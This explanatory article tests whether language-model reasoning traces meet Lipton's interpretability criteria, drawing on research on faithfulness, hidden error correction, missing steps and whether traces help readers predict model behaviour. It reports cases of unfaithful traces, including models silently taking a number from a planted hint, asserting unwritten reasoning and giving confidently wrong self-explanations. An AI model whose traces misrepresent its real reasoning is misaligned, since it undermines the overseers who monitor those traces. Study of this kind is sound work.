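# Do chain-of-thought reasoning traces meet the classic criteria for interpretable models?

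## What are the three criteria, and what is a reasoning trace?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. People ask for it when a score on test data leaves out something they care about. For example, a program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend can be accurate and still discriminate by race. For a long time, most of the models discussed in this context returned only a number or a label. Many large language models now write a passage of ordinary prose that works through the problem before they give an answer. This passage is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

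A reasoning trace is readable text, but the network that produces it consists of billions of numerical parameters that nobody can read, and researchers often treat the trace as a view into the network. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the central claims depended on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation. Whether a trace can support such claims depends on what "interpretable" means, and surveys of the field still use the definitions from a 2016 workshop paper.

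### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and sorted the meanings in use into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns the question "how does the model work?" Post-hoc explanation concerns "what else can the model tell me?" and may not reveal how the model works. Examples of post-hoc explanation include a doctor defending a treatment plan by pointing to a similar earlier case, and software highlighting the pixels to which an image classifier is most sensitive.

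Post-hoc explanation is attractive because it works on opaque models without reducing their accuracy, but it can mislead. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses the moves in a game and a separate model explains the strategy in words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its commentary can sound right whether or not it describes how the first model picks its moves. Lipton worries more generally that anyone who tunes explanations until people like them may produce plausible falsehoods, deliberately or not.

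A reasoning trace doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is verbal commentary, like the output of that second model, but a single network produces both the trace and the answer, and it uses the trace as part of its input when it computes the answer. The trace could therefore be part of the mechanism, so it makes sense to hold it to the standards for transparency. Lipton gives three: simulatability, for the model as a whole; decomposability, for its parts; and algorithmic transparency, for the way it learned.

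### The criteria at work on a loan rule

Lipton notes that the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression, a standard method that weights each feature of an applicant and adds up the results. FICO named interpretability as a reason for the choice. Its features include the average age of a person's accounts, the number of accounts in good standing, the number of late payments and the debt ratio. Here is an invented rule with those four features, applied to an invented applicant.

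| Feature | Points | This applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | +40 |
| Average age of accounts | +2 per year | 6 years | +12 |
| Accounts in good standing | +3 each | 4 | +12 |
| Late payments | −10 each | 1 | −10 |
| Debt ratio | −0.5 per percentage point | 30% | −15 |
| **Score** | | | **39** |

The lender approves loans at 40 points or more, so this applicant misses by one.

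A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The loan rule easily meets this criterion because it needs only four multiplications, four additions or subtractions and a comparison with 40, and a person working by hand will get the same total as the computer, 39.

Lipton points out that simulatability can refer to the total size of a model or to the length of one inference, and a large model may need only a short inference. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with twenty levels can have more than a million endpoints, yet any one applicant passes through only twenty questions. A person can follow one applicant through the tree in a few minutes but cannot hold the whole tree in mind. The tree therefore meets the criterion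 if it refers to the length of one inference, but not if it refers to the total size of the model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, addresses this problem by limiting its standard decision trees to six levels.

No type of model is automatically transparent. Lipton warns that a linear model with a great many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The word "reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks people could disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude at most, because human cognitive capacity is so limited.

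*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. In the loan rule, an applicant would recognise every input, and every weight is easy to interpret. For example, one late payment subtracts ten points, the same number that five years of account history adds. The calculations are sums of these points. The criterion disqualifies models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, even if their arithmetic is simple.

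Even here, Lipton advises some suspicion, because a weight can look meaningful but depend heavily on which other features are in the model. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Likewise, if the lender added the applicant's age to the loan rule as a fifth feature, the two points per year of account history could shrink or even change sign, because older people tend to have older accounts. "Two points per year" therefore explains how the rule uses account age, but it is much weaker evidence of how account age affects repayment.

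*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, applies to the learning algorithm. The question is whether people understand how training arrives at the model and can guarantee something about the result, including on data they have not seen yet. Suppose the lender got the weights by logistic regression on past loans and then rescaled them into points. The error that logistic regression minimises has the shape of a single bowl when plotted against the weights. Provided no feature duplicates the others and no combination of features separates good loans from bad ones perfectly, the bowl has one lowest point, and any sound optimiser ends up there. Two lenders with the same records get the same rule. Deep networks offer no such guarantee: the methods for training them work very well in practice, but Lipton judged that nobody understood why or could promise in advance that they would work on a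 new problem. (People, Lipton adds, meet none of the three criteria either.)

Changes to the loan rule show that a model can meet one criterion and fail another. If the features are renamed X1 to X4 and the key is withheld, the clerk can still compute 39 but can no longer say what any of it means. If the rule has four thousand well-labelled features, each weight still makes sense and training still finds a unique best solution, but nobody will work through the sum by hand. If the rule is replaced with a neural network small enough to work through with pencil and paper, training may produce different weights from different random starting points. Lipton concludes that a claim of interpretability means little unless the person making it says which definition they mean.

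### How "algorithmic transparency" changed its meaning

Later authors kept Lipton's three names but changed the definition of algorithmic transparency. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) write that the term "can be seen in different ways". They first define it as the user's ability to understand how a model produces an output from its input, then present Lipton's argument about the shape of the error as if it were the same idea. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to understand the procedure that generates the output. Their example is nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a new case the label of the most similar stored case. By 2026, at least one study had dropped the learning algorithm from the definition.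 Billa and colleagues, who credit Lipton for the framework, call a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny.

The two readings lead to different conclusions. A nearest-neighbour classifier hardly learns, since it just stores its examples, so people must find it transparent because of how it predicts. By contrast, Belle and Papantonis mark all three criteria as "not applicable" to support vector machines, an older family of classifiers. Yet training one is a convex problem, meaning that any minimum the search finds is as good as the best one. On Lipton's reading, that gives support vector machines nearly as strong a claim to algorithmic transparency as linear regression.

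The shift also affects how the criteria relate to one another. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues present them as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting is fairly natural if algorithmic transparency means a clear path from input to output, because nobody can carry out a calculation by hand without a clear path to follow. The nesting fails under Lipton's definition, as the pencil-and-paper neural network shows.

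Both readings raise real questions about reasoning traces, and each needs its own test. Lipton's reading concerns the training that makes a network produce traces, while the later one concerns how much of the path from question to answer is visible.

### How a language model produces a trace

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its *weights* are numerical parameters set during training and fixed while the model is in use. In one *forward pass*, the model converts its input tokens into lists of numbers, sends these through a series of layers that combine them with the weights, and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token according to those probabilities. Each forward pass yields only one token, so the software runs the model in a loop to generate longer text.

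Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop down compactly. Let S(0) be the user's input and let M stand for the network together with the choice of a token. Then

S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k)).

At each turn the network takes in everything so far, the user's question and its own earlier output alike, and adds one token at the end. (The choice of token involves chance. Levy and colleagues handle this by counting the random seed as part of the call, which makes M an ordinary function.)

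Barez and colleagues use the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. In a typical trace, the model first writes that the perimeter is the sum of the sides and that the hypotenuse is missing. It then applies Pythagoras' theorem, calculates 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5, 12 and 13 to get 30. When the text ends in "the square root of 169 is", a forward pass over the whole text so far produces "13". That "13" then becomes input, just like the 5 and the 12 that the user typed, so a later pass can look up the hypotenuse when it has to produce the sum.

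The tokens are also the only information carried from one pass to the next. Practical systems store some intermediate results in a key-value cache, but Levy and colleagues point out that this only saves time, because the network could recompute the whole cache from the tokens. Each pass can do only a limited amount of work, which grows slightly with the length of the text but does not depend on how hard the question is. By spreading a problem over many passes, the model can carry out longer computations than a single pass allows.

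Some models produce traces because the user asks them to think step by step, and others because their developers trained them to do it on every hard question. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide from the period of GPT-5.5, gives trace lengths ranging from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

A probability formula captures the order of events. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, split the joint probability of a trace and an answer into two factors:

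p(trace, answer | input) = p(trace | input) × p(answer | input, trace).

The network first draws a trace given the question, and then draws an answer given the question and that trace. The same question can lead to many different traces, so the overall probability of an answer is a sum over all of them:

p(answer | input) = Σ p(trace | input) × p(answer | input, trace), summed over every possible trace.

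Suppose only two traces are possible for the triangle. The network produces the careful one with probability 0.7 and then answers "30" with probability 0.95. It produces a muddled one with probability 0.3 and then answers "30" with probability 0.4. The chance of a correct answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785. With real traces, the sum has far too many terms to compute, so Zhou and colleagues train their models on a lower bound that approximates it. They also distinguish this total from the probability that the model gives the same answer with no trace, which can be quite different.

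The formula follows from the rules of probability and holds for any system that outputs a trace and then an answer, so it is not evidence that the trace matters. Whether the trace matters depends on the term p(answer | input, trace), which includes both the question and the trace. At one extreme, this probability is the same whatever the trace contains, so the trace has no effect on the answer. At the other, the question makes no further difference once the trace is given, so it affects the answer only through the written text. A given network on a given question can fall anywhere in between, and only experiments can show where.

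### The network, the run and the text

A question like "is this model interpretable?" can refer to three things. The *network* is the weights and the function they define for every possible input. A *run* is everything the network computes in answering one question, across all its forward passes and layers. The *text* is the written trace, which a person can read. Levy and colleagues make a related distinction between reasoning tokens, the symbols the network takes back in as input, and reasoning text, which is what those symbols mean to a reader of English.

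The distinction hardly matters in the loan example. The rule corresponds to the network, and the working for one applicant is both the run and its text, because every step is on the page. The working also shows every weight, so anyone who has seen the table can apply the rule to the next applicant. A language model's trace of a thousand tokens comes from a thousand forward passes, but it shows neither the weights nor the many intermediate numbers computed in each pass.

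Lipton framed the criteria for models, and the network itself fails them. Nobody can step through billions of weights, and Belle and Papantonis list multi-layer neural networks as meeting none of the three. But Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that one can explain a single example instead of the model. The criteria are much more interesting when applied to one run, or to the text of one trace, but they are also easier to misuse, because readers may wrongly infer from readable text that the network is transparent.

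Most users see, at most, a summary of a model's reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, the reasoning text that the company's interface returns is always a summary written by a different model, and the newest models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw tokens of its hosted models and offers summaries. In Anthropic's sample response, on the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the summary consists of three lines of division and the result, 21. A reader can check the arithmetic but cannot tell what the summariser left out. Raw traces are available from models that anyone can download and run, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes how that model puts its reasoning in a separate output channel. A test of whether traces meet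 Lipton's criteria needs raw traces, because a test run on summaries would also be evaluating the summariser.

*Faithfulness* connects the text to the run. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. It contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The lender could blame the late payment in a letter to the declined applicant. That explanation would be plausible and fairly faithful, because without the late payment the score would be 49. Blaming the applicant's postcode might convince just as many people, but it would be false because the rule doesn't use the postcode.

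Barez and colleagues give a more exact version for traces. A trace is faithful if it correctly describes the causally important parts of the computation and how they lead to the output. It may leave out the rest, and they link this allowance to a looser form of Lipton's decomposability. In their triangle example, someone adds a false hint to the question, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". If the model then copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, the trace still reads as a derivation, even though the number came from the hint. They also want traces to be sound, meaning that the reasoning is correct, but they are inconsistent about whether this is required. They say soundness is not strictly required, because a network can itself reason badly, but then include it among conditions that are jointly necessary. The first position seems better, because a trace that accurately records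 a mistake is still faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg add two cautions that apply to traces. The first is that faithfulness comes in degrees, so an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or kind of input but not for another. The second is that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. Their example was attention, a component of language models that shows which words the network weights most heavily. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until experiments around 2019 cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot test faithfulness by judging how good an explanation looks, because anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation by eye would already understand the model and not need one.

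## If a reader carries out the written steps, does the model's answer come out?

A clerk who does the loan rule's sums on the page and gets 39 has both simulated the model and checked its working. For a run of a language model, checking the written working is a separate task from simulating the model, which would take any person far too long.

### The arithmetic of a single run

Even a very small network does too much arithmetic for a person to carry out by hand. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters to solve school mathematics problems. Such a model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token takes about 250 million operations. (This excludes the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.) A person doing one operation every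 ten seconds without rest would need about 79 years to produce one token. For a model with 32 billion parameters, still modest by current standards, it would take about 20,000 years.

Reading the trace is a much smaller task. A trace of 10,000 tokens, well within the range that OpenAI gives, is roughly 7,500 English words, which takes half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Checking it takes longer. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) divided 1,260 traces into steps, mostly single sentences. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the traces of QwQ-32B, an older open model, averaged 456 steps. At a minute per step, checking a trace of that length would take about seven and a half hours.

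Lipton thought people might disagree about "reasonable time" by a few orders of magnitude. Reading 10,000 tokens takes half an hour, but working through them by hand would take 790,000 years even with the small network. That is about ten orders of magnitude longer, so the run isn't simulatable under any sensible definition of "reasonable."

Reading a trace is quicker than reproducing the network's computation because the reader skips most of the work. The network had to select each token from its whole vocabulary, while the reader is given the tokens already selected. A reader who knows some geometry can use their own knowledge of arithmetic and English to check that 25 + 144 = 169 in the triangle trace, but this doesn't let them calculate that the network would write that line next. This leaves a weaker form of simulatability, which requires only that someone who carries out the written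 steps arrives at the model's answer.

### How much the reader contributes

Experiments with language models as the readers show that this requirement is hard to test. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave weaker models the traces of stronger ones. With complete traces, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger models' accuracy, with average gaps of 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on logic puzzles. The weakest reader solved only 16% of the AIME problems with its own reasoning.

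Cheng and colleagues then cut each trace into ten segments and had the readers answer immediately after seeing longer and longer portions. They looked at cases where the stronger model was right and the reader eventually was too. On AIME, 94.5% of the readers' first correct answers came only once the trace had stated the answer, so the readers could copy it. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% came before that point, and some readers did better than others even without a trace, which suggests that they were drawing on their own knowledge. When readers were allowed to continue the reasoning themselves, 88% of first correct answers on AIME came before the trace had stated the answer. A reader can therefore reach the model's answer by following the steps, but also by copying it, already knowing it or finishing the reasoning alone.

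Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, dealt with the copying by having another model delete explicit statements of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, agreement among five models rose from 25% to 66% when they worked from a shared trace. Some of this agreement was on wrong answers, which is good evidence that the written steps guide readers, because models that ignored the trace would have had little reason to make the same mistake. Poor traces could also lower a better model's score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 43% with its own traces but 24% with those of a model that has 1.5 billion parameters. The study's fifteen human participants only rated how clear the traces were and did not use them to work out answers, largely because many lacked the medical expertise.

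Readers who already have an answer in front of them may barely check the steps. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for numbered solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. These were solutions written on request, which may be tidier than raw reasoning traces. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 contained a false step. (The label covers any false claim, whether or not the answer depended on it.)

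The researchers then asked other models to find the errors, and for some solutions they supplied a false answer key. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of flawed solutions the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, flagging rose by 58 points, and the models blamed an intermediate step in 83% of the newly flagged cases. Human experts also struggle to locate errors. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first one.

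### When the written steps lead somewhere else

A literal reader does what each line says and adds nothing, so the result doesn't depend on the reader's competence. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which this reader and the model get different answers. In a version of their triangle problem, the model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16. A few lines later it adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides, without mentioning the change. The literal reader gets 5 + 12 + 16 = 33, while the model answers 30. This is *silent error correction*. If it happens, something other than the written steps supplied the 13.

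The triangle illustrates what a model may do, but the evidence that real models do it is weaker than Barez and colleagues suggest. They write that such errors appear frequently in multi-step mathematics and cite *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025). That paper reports a search for these "restoration errors", mistakes that later steps quietly repair, in an appendix of negative results. The researchers collected answers from five models of the GPT-4o generation on about 23,000 mathematics and science problems, and used another model to look for such mistakes. The checking model flagged between 0% and 2.14% of the correct responses, depending on which model had answered and the set of problems. The researchers concluded that they had no evidence of restoration errors beyond cases where the model had probably seen the problem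 during training and could recall the answer.

One of their examples does show what a repair looks like. Raj cuts some bananas from a tree, leaving 100. He has eaten 70 and has "twice as many remaining in his basket". GPT-4o calls the number in the basket y and writes y = 2 × y. Two steps later it writes y = 2 × 70 = 140 and gets the correct total of 310. A reader who followed the first equation literally would conclude that y is zero and get 170. Other flagged cases are less convincing. In one, DeepSeek V3 calculates a negative price for a banana and writes that it will treat the price as positive, so the correction is not silent.

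A repair like this doesn't require an elaborate hidden calculation. The words "twice as many" were still in the input when GPT-4o produced the 140. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicts on this basis that models should recover most easily from a miscopied number, because the original is still there to copy again. Calculation errors should be harder to repair, and errors that the text has already repeated hardest. In the triangle case, 169 is still in the text, so a later pass could take the square root again.

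Newer reasoning models often write their corrections into the trace. Lee and colleagues found that the traces in their collection contained, on average, about 19 checks of a recent step and about 6 checks of the whole solution. Written corrections are easier for a reader to follow than unwritten ones, but the reader can't carry out every line in order and has to judge which lines the model has since withdrawn.

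Missing steps are a more serious and better documented obstacle. One problem from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, asks for which n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds a solution for n = 1 and tries one set of numbers for n = 2, which fails. It then refers to a "careful examination of the constraints" and concludes that there are no solutions for any larger n. The answer is correct, but the trace doesn't include that examination, so a reader can't carry it out. Arcuschin and colleagues manually confirmed shortcuts of this kind in 13 of the model's 69 correct answers without extended reasoning and in 5 of 114 with it. They confirmed 2 in 172 correct answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

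The same gap appears in a much simpler task, counting the items in a list. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a frontier model that stops its tally at 93 and then writes "I'll settle on 198 as my count". The list did contain 198 items, but a reader who followed the written steps would get 93. The study also examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the answer could not be derived from the visible reasoning. This proportion is probably much lower when models count correctly.

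### A test with traces that a program can check

Most of this evidence relies on people or language models to judge whether a step is valid. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this by using iGSM, which generates artificial school maths problems and records exactly which quantities each answer depends on. In a simplified version of one of their examples, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the total number of organs in the marsh.

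The correct trace gives 21 manatees, 21 salivary glands per manatee and 21 + 18 organs per manatee, then multiplies the organs per manatee by the number of manatees. All numbers wrap around at 23, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 21 + 18 is 16 and 16 × 21 is 14. A program counts a trace as valid if it defines every name before using it, uses the quantities the problem prescribes at each step, gets the arithmetic right and ends by defining the quantity in the question. The program marks the answer separately.

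The researchers trained a model from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, including some harder than any in training.

| Operations in the problem | Answers that were correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (hardest in training) | 98.8% | 0.5% |
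| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

Within the training range, almost every correct answer came with a valid trace. At 23 operations, nearly a third of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Training for twice as long made little difference.

A reader who followed the steps literally would get stuck in 366 of the 750 invalid traces behind that last figure, usually at a line that made no formal sense, such as one with a letter the trace had never defined. The other 384 contain no such flaw and no arithmetic error, so carrying out the steps produces the model's answer. Their faults show up only when the traces are compared with the problem. In one trace, for instance, the model has to add 7 to the number of organs in an owl but adds it to the number of cells instead. Both numbers happen to be zero, so the error doesn't change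 the answer.

Such coincidences are probably more common here than in ordinary arithmetic, because there are only 23 possible values and any multiplication by zero wipes out earlier mistakes. The 31.6% figure is therefore specific to this setting. But the result shows that a trace can pass the literal reader's test without being a valid derivation. This also happens in ordinary word problems when the answer is wrong. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a problem about 16 eggs, 3 of which someone eats for breakfast. The trace multiplies the two numbers, though nothing in the question requires it, and makes no other mistake. An automatic detector that checked traces for internal signs of error flagged 12% of the traces in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, and 18.3% of the correct traces.

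Puduppully and colleagues also deliberately damaged the training traces, most drastically by giving each problem a trace from an unrelated problem. The resulting model never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. In one problem, a bass has 11 of a certain bone, a shark has the same number, and the question is how many the shark has. The model writes a trace about canned peas and canned broth that ends in 0, then correctly answers 11, so the result a reader would get by carrying out the written steps is unrelated to the model's answer.

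The 82% average most likely reflects short problems that the network solves without any help from the swapped trace. Most of the problems in the average are short, and the model solved nearly all of those with up to four operations, but only 30% at eleven operations and 20% at fifteen. On the harder problems outside the training range, it scored about 17%, barely above the roughly 15% that comes from always answering zero. A model trained to answer with no trace did slightly better within the training range, at 87.6%, so the 82% is not evidence that irrelevant text helps.

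The researchers also trained a model on scrambled traces, in which the tokens from the first 30% of the sentences were put in random order. The model learned to write a block of gibberish followed by proper sentences. On problems with fifteen operations, it answered 75% correctly, against 25% for the model with no trace, so the trace clearly helped. In one example, the readable part begins with the values 13 and 22, both correct, which the model had picked out of the gibberish. A person could not have carried out the gibberish as written steps, but the model evidently used it.

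In a last set of experiments, Puduppully and colleagues found that the model left out unnecessary steps at least partly because of its training examples and the way the questions were posed. Earlier researchers had taken the absence of such steps as a sign that the model plans ahead. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces at fifteen operations were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. When they kept the text of some problems and changed only the final question, the original model sometimes computed quantities that only the old question had needed.

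Puduppully and colleagues claim that a correct answer and a plausible trace are not enough to show that the trace is a valid derivation, and that reliability on familiar problems may not carry over to harder ones. Because their models are tiny and their problems artificial, they consider it unwarranted to extrapolate directly to frontier systems. They did not measure whether traces faithfully record the computation, and an invalid trace does not prove that the network did no useful reasoning internally. They also do not dispute that people can learn something from monitoring imperfect traces.

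### Why the reader needs the raw trace

The summaries that Anthropic and OpenAI show instead of raw traces could easily hide the failures described here. If a summariser condensed the triangle trace to "the hypotenuse is 13, so the perimeter is 30", a reader who followed those steps would reach the model's answer without ever seeing the 16.

People outside the companies therefore depend on what developers report about their own traces. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish some evidence that their models' traces are legible, but define legibility differently. The paper proposes a common score from 0 to 4 for whether a person with the user's language skills can follow the reasoning unaided.

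A literal reader needs the steps to be present as well as legible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores this separately as coverage, meaning how much of the reasoning the model needed appears in the trace. The scale runs from 0, for a trace made of filler, to 4, for something like a complete proof. A trace in a language the user cannot read may score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The counting trace that breaks off at 93 is easy to read, but its steps don't get the reader to 198. Even when coverage is high, a grader can't tell whether something else, such as a hint in the question, produced the answer.

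## Can a reader of the trace predict what the model would do on a different input?

The declined loan applicant can use the lender's rule to work out what would have changed the decision. One more account in good standing, for example, would have raised the score to 42, enough for approval. The lender's rule and a decision tree both cover every possible input, so a reader who can simulate either model can predict its output on inputs nobody has run.

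A reasoning trace covers only one run. If a language model reviewed the same application and its trace gave the late payment as the reason to decline, a reader would learn that the late payment mattered, but not how much another account would have helped. A text can cover every input if it states a general rule. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Anyone who knew that rule could predict every refusal. Traces usually work through a particular case instead of stating such a rule.

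In the probability formula from the first section, an answer depends on p(trace | input) and p(answer | input, trace). Reading one trace can help with the second factor, because it may show how the model got from that trace to its answer. But on a new input the model writes a new trace, and the reader has to guess what it will contain.

Even the same input can lead to different text. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B explained a short animation script 30 times. The script defines a function, randomNum(max, min), and randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated this range in 26 of the 30 responses, usually after doing each step of the arithmetic correctly. A reader who saw only one of the four correct responses would probably have expected the next one to be correct too. When the researchers renamed the two parameters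 "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

### Measuring prediction

*Counterfactual simulatability* is how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's output on changed inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the usual test in two phases. A predictor P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and a changed input x′, and predicts the answer to x′. It then predicts again with the explanation e as well:

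phase 1: prediction = P(x, y, x′)

phase 2: prediction = P(x, y, e, x′)

The first phase is needed because a predictor can often guess the answer without help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, score an explanation by the improvement between the phases, and then divide that by the largest improvement possible:

simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

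normalised gain = simulatability gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 32B, predictors were right 71.2% of the time without its explanations and 81.4% with them. The gain is about 10 percentage points out of a possible 29, so the normalised gain is 36%. A normalised gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

Early versions of the test used people as predictors. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped users predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. In 2023, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, applied the idea to large language models. According to Mayne and colleagues, it measured predictors' accuracy only when they had the explanation, so its score couldn't separate what the explanation added from what they would have guessed anyway.

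One of their examples also shows that prediction can depend on knowledge the explanation doesn't supply. A model's explanation for why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. To predict its answer to a follow-up question, whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill.

### How much explanations help people and models

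The most favourable results come from Mayne and colleagues, who used other language models as predictors. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets. One question, for example, describes a patient and asks whether he has heart disease. The new input is usually another case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features. Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average across five predictors, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%.

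These explanations were written for the user. For the Qwen 3 family, the researchers also tested the raw reasoning traces, which helped the predictors less. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the useful information may have been harder to find in the traces. The researchers had also asked the models to name the important features in their explanations but had not asked for this in their traces.

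About 90% of the benefit remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3 percentage points for the other four families. They take the remainder of the benefit as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such knowledge by training two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and found no advantage for self-prediction.

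Some explanations misled the predictors. For the ten models that Mayne and colleagues checked in detail, all five predictors were wrong in 6% to 15% of cases after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, on the principle that it should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though a reader applying that principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

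Randomness in the models' answers accounts for some, but not most, of the remaining errors. A predictor that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with the 36% that predictors achieved with the explanations. Mayne and colleagues add that a perfectly faithful model would report its own uncertainty, and that they never saw a model do this.

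Results with people are much weaker. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave 28 volunteers yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and had them predict its answers to altered questions. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanations, which were either step-by-step reasoning or justifications written after the answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

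The volunteers' comments suggest why. They did well when an explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the new question, but some changed a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that did not matter. One participant predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, reasoning that it had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

Language models given the same task improved far more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Those models could also decline to guess, so part of the improvement may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model's improvement at this task is therefore poor evidence that a human reader would improve as much.

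### Predicting behaviour in ordinary use

Karvonen and colleagues built a test from messier material than heart disease questions with a handful of listed features, mainly using real conversations between users and chatbots. They sampled 30 responses to each prompt and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. An automated investigator then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. The predictors, again language models, judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points.

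On this test, the explanations models gave when asked about their actions did not improve predictions. This held for models with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, and for five predictors of very different strength. Training the models to give better explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models confidently named specific causes that were often wrong.

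The results probably differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the choice of cases. The test used behaviour selected because it had surprised a strong model, so it provides little evidence about how well explanations work when a model does something ordinary, though readers most need help with surprising behaviour.

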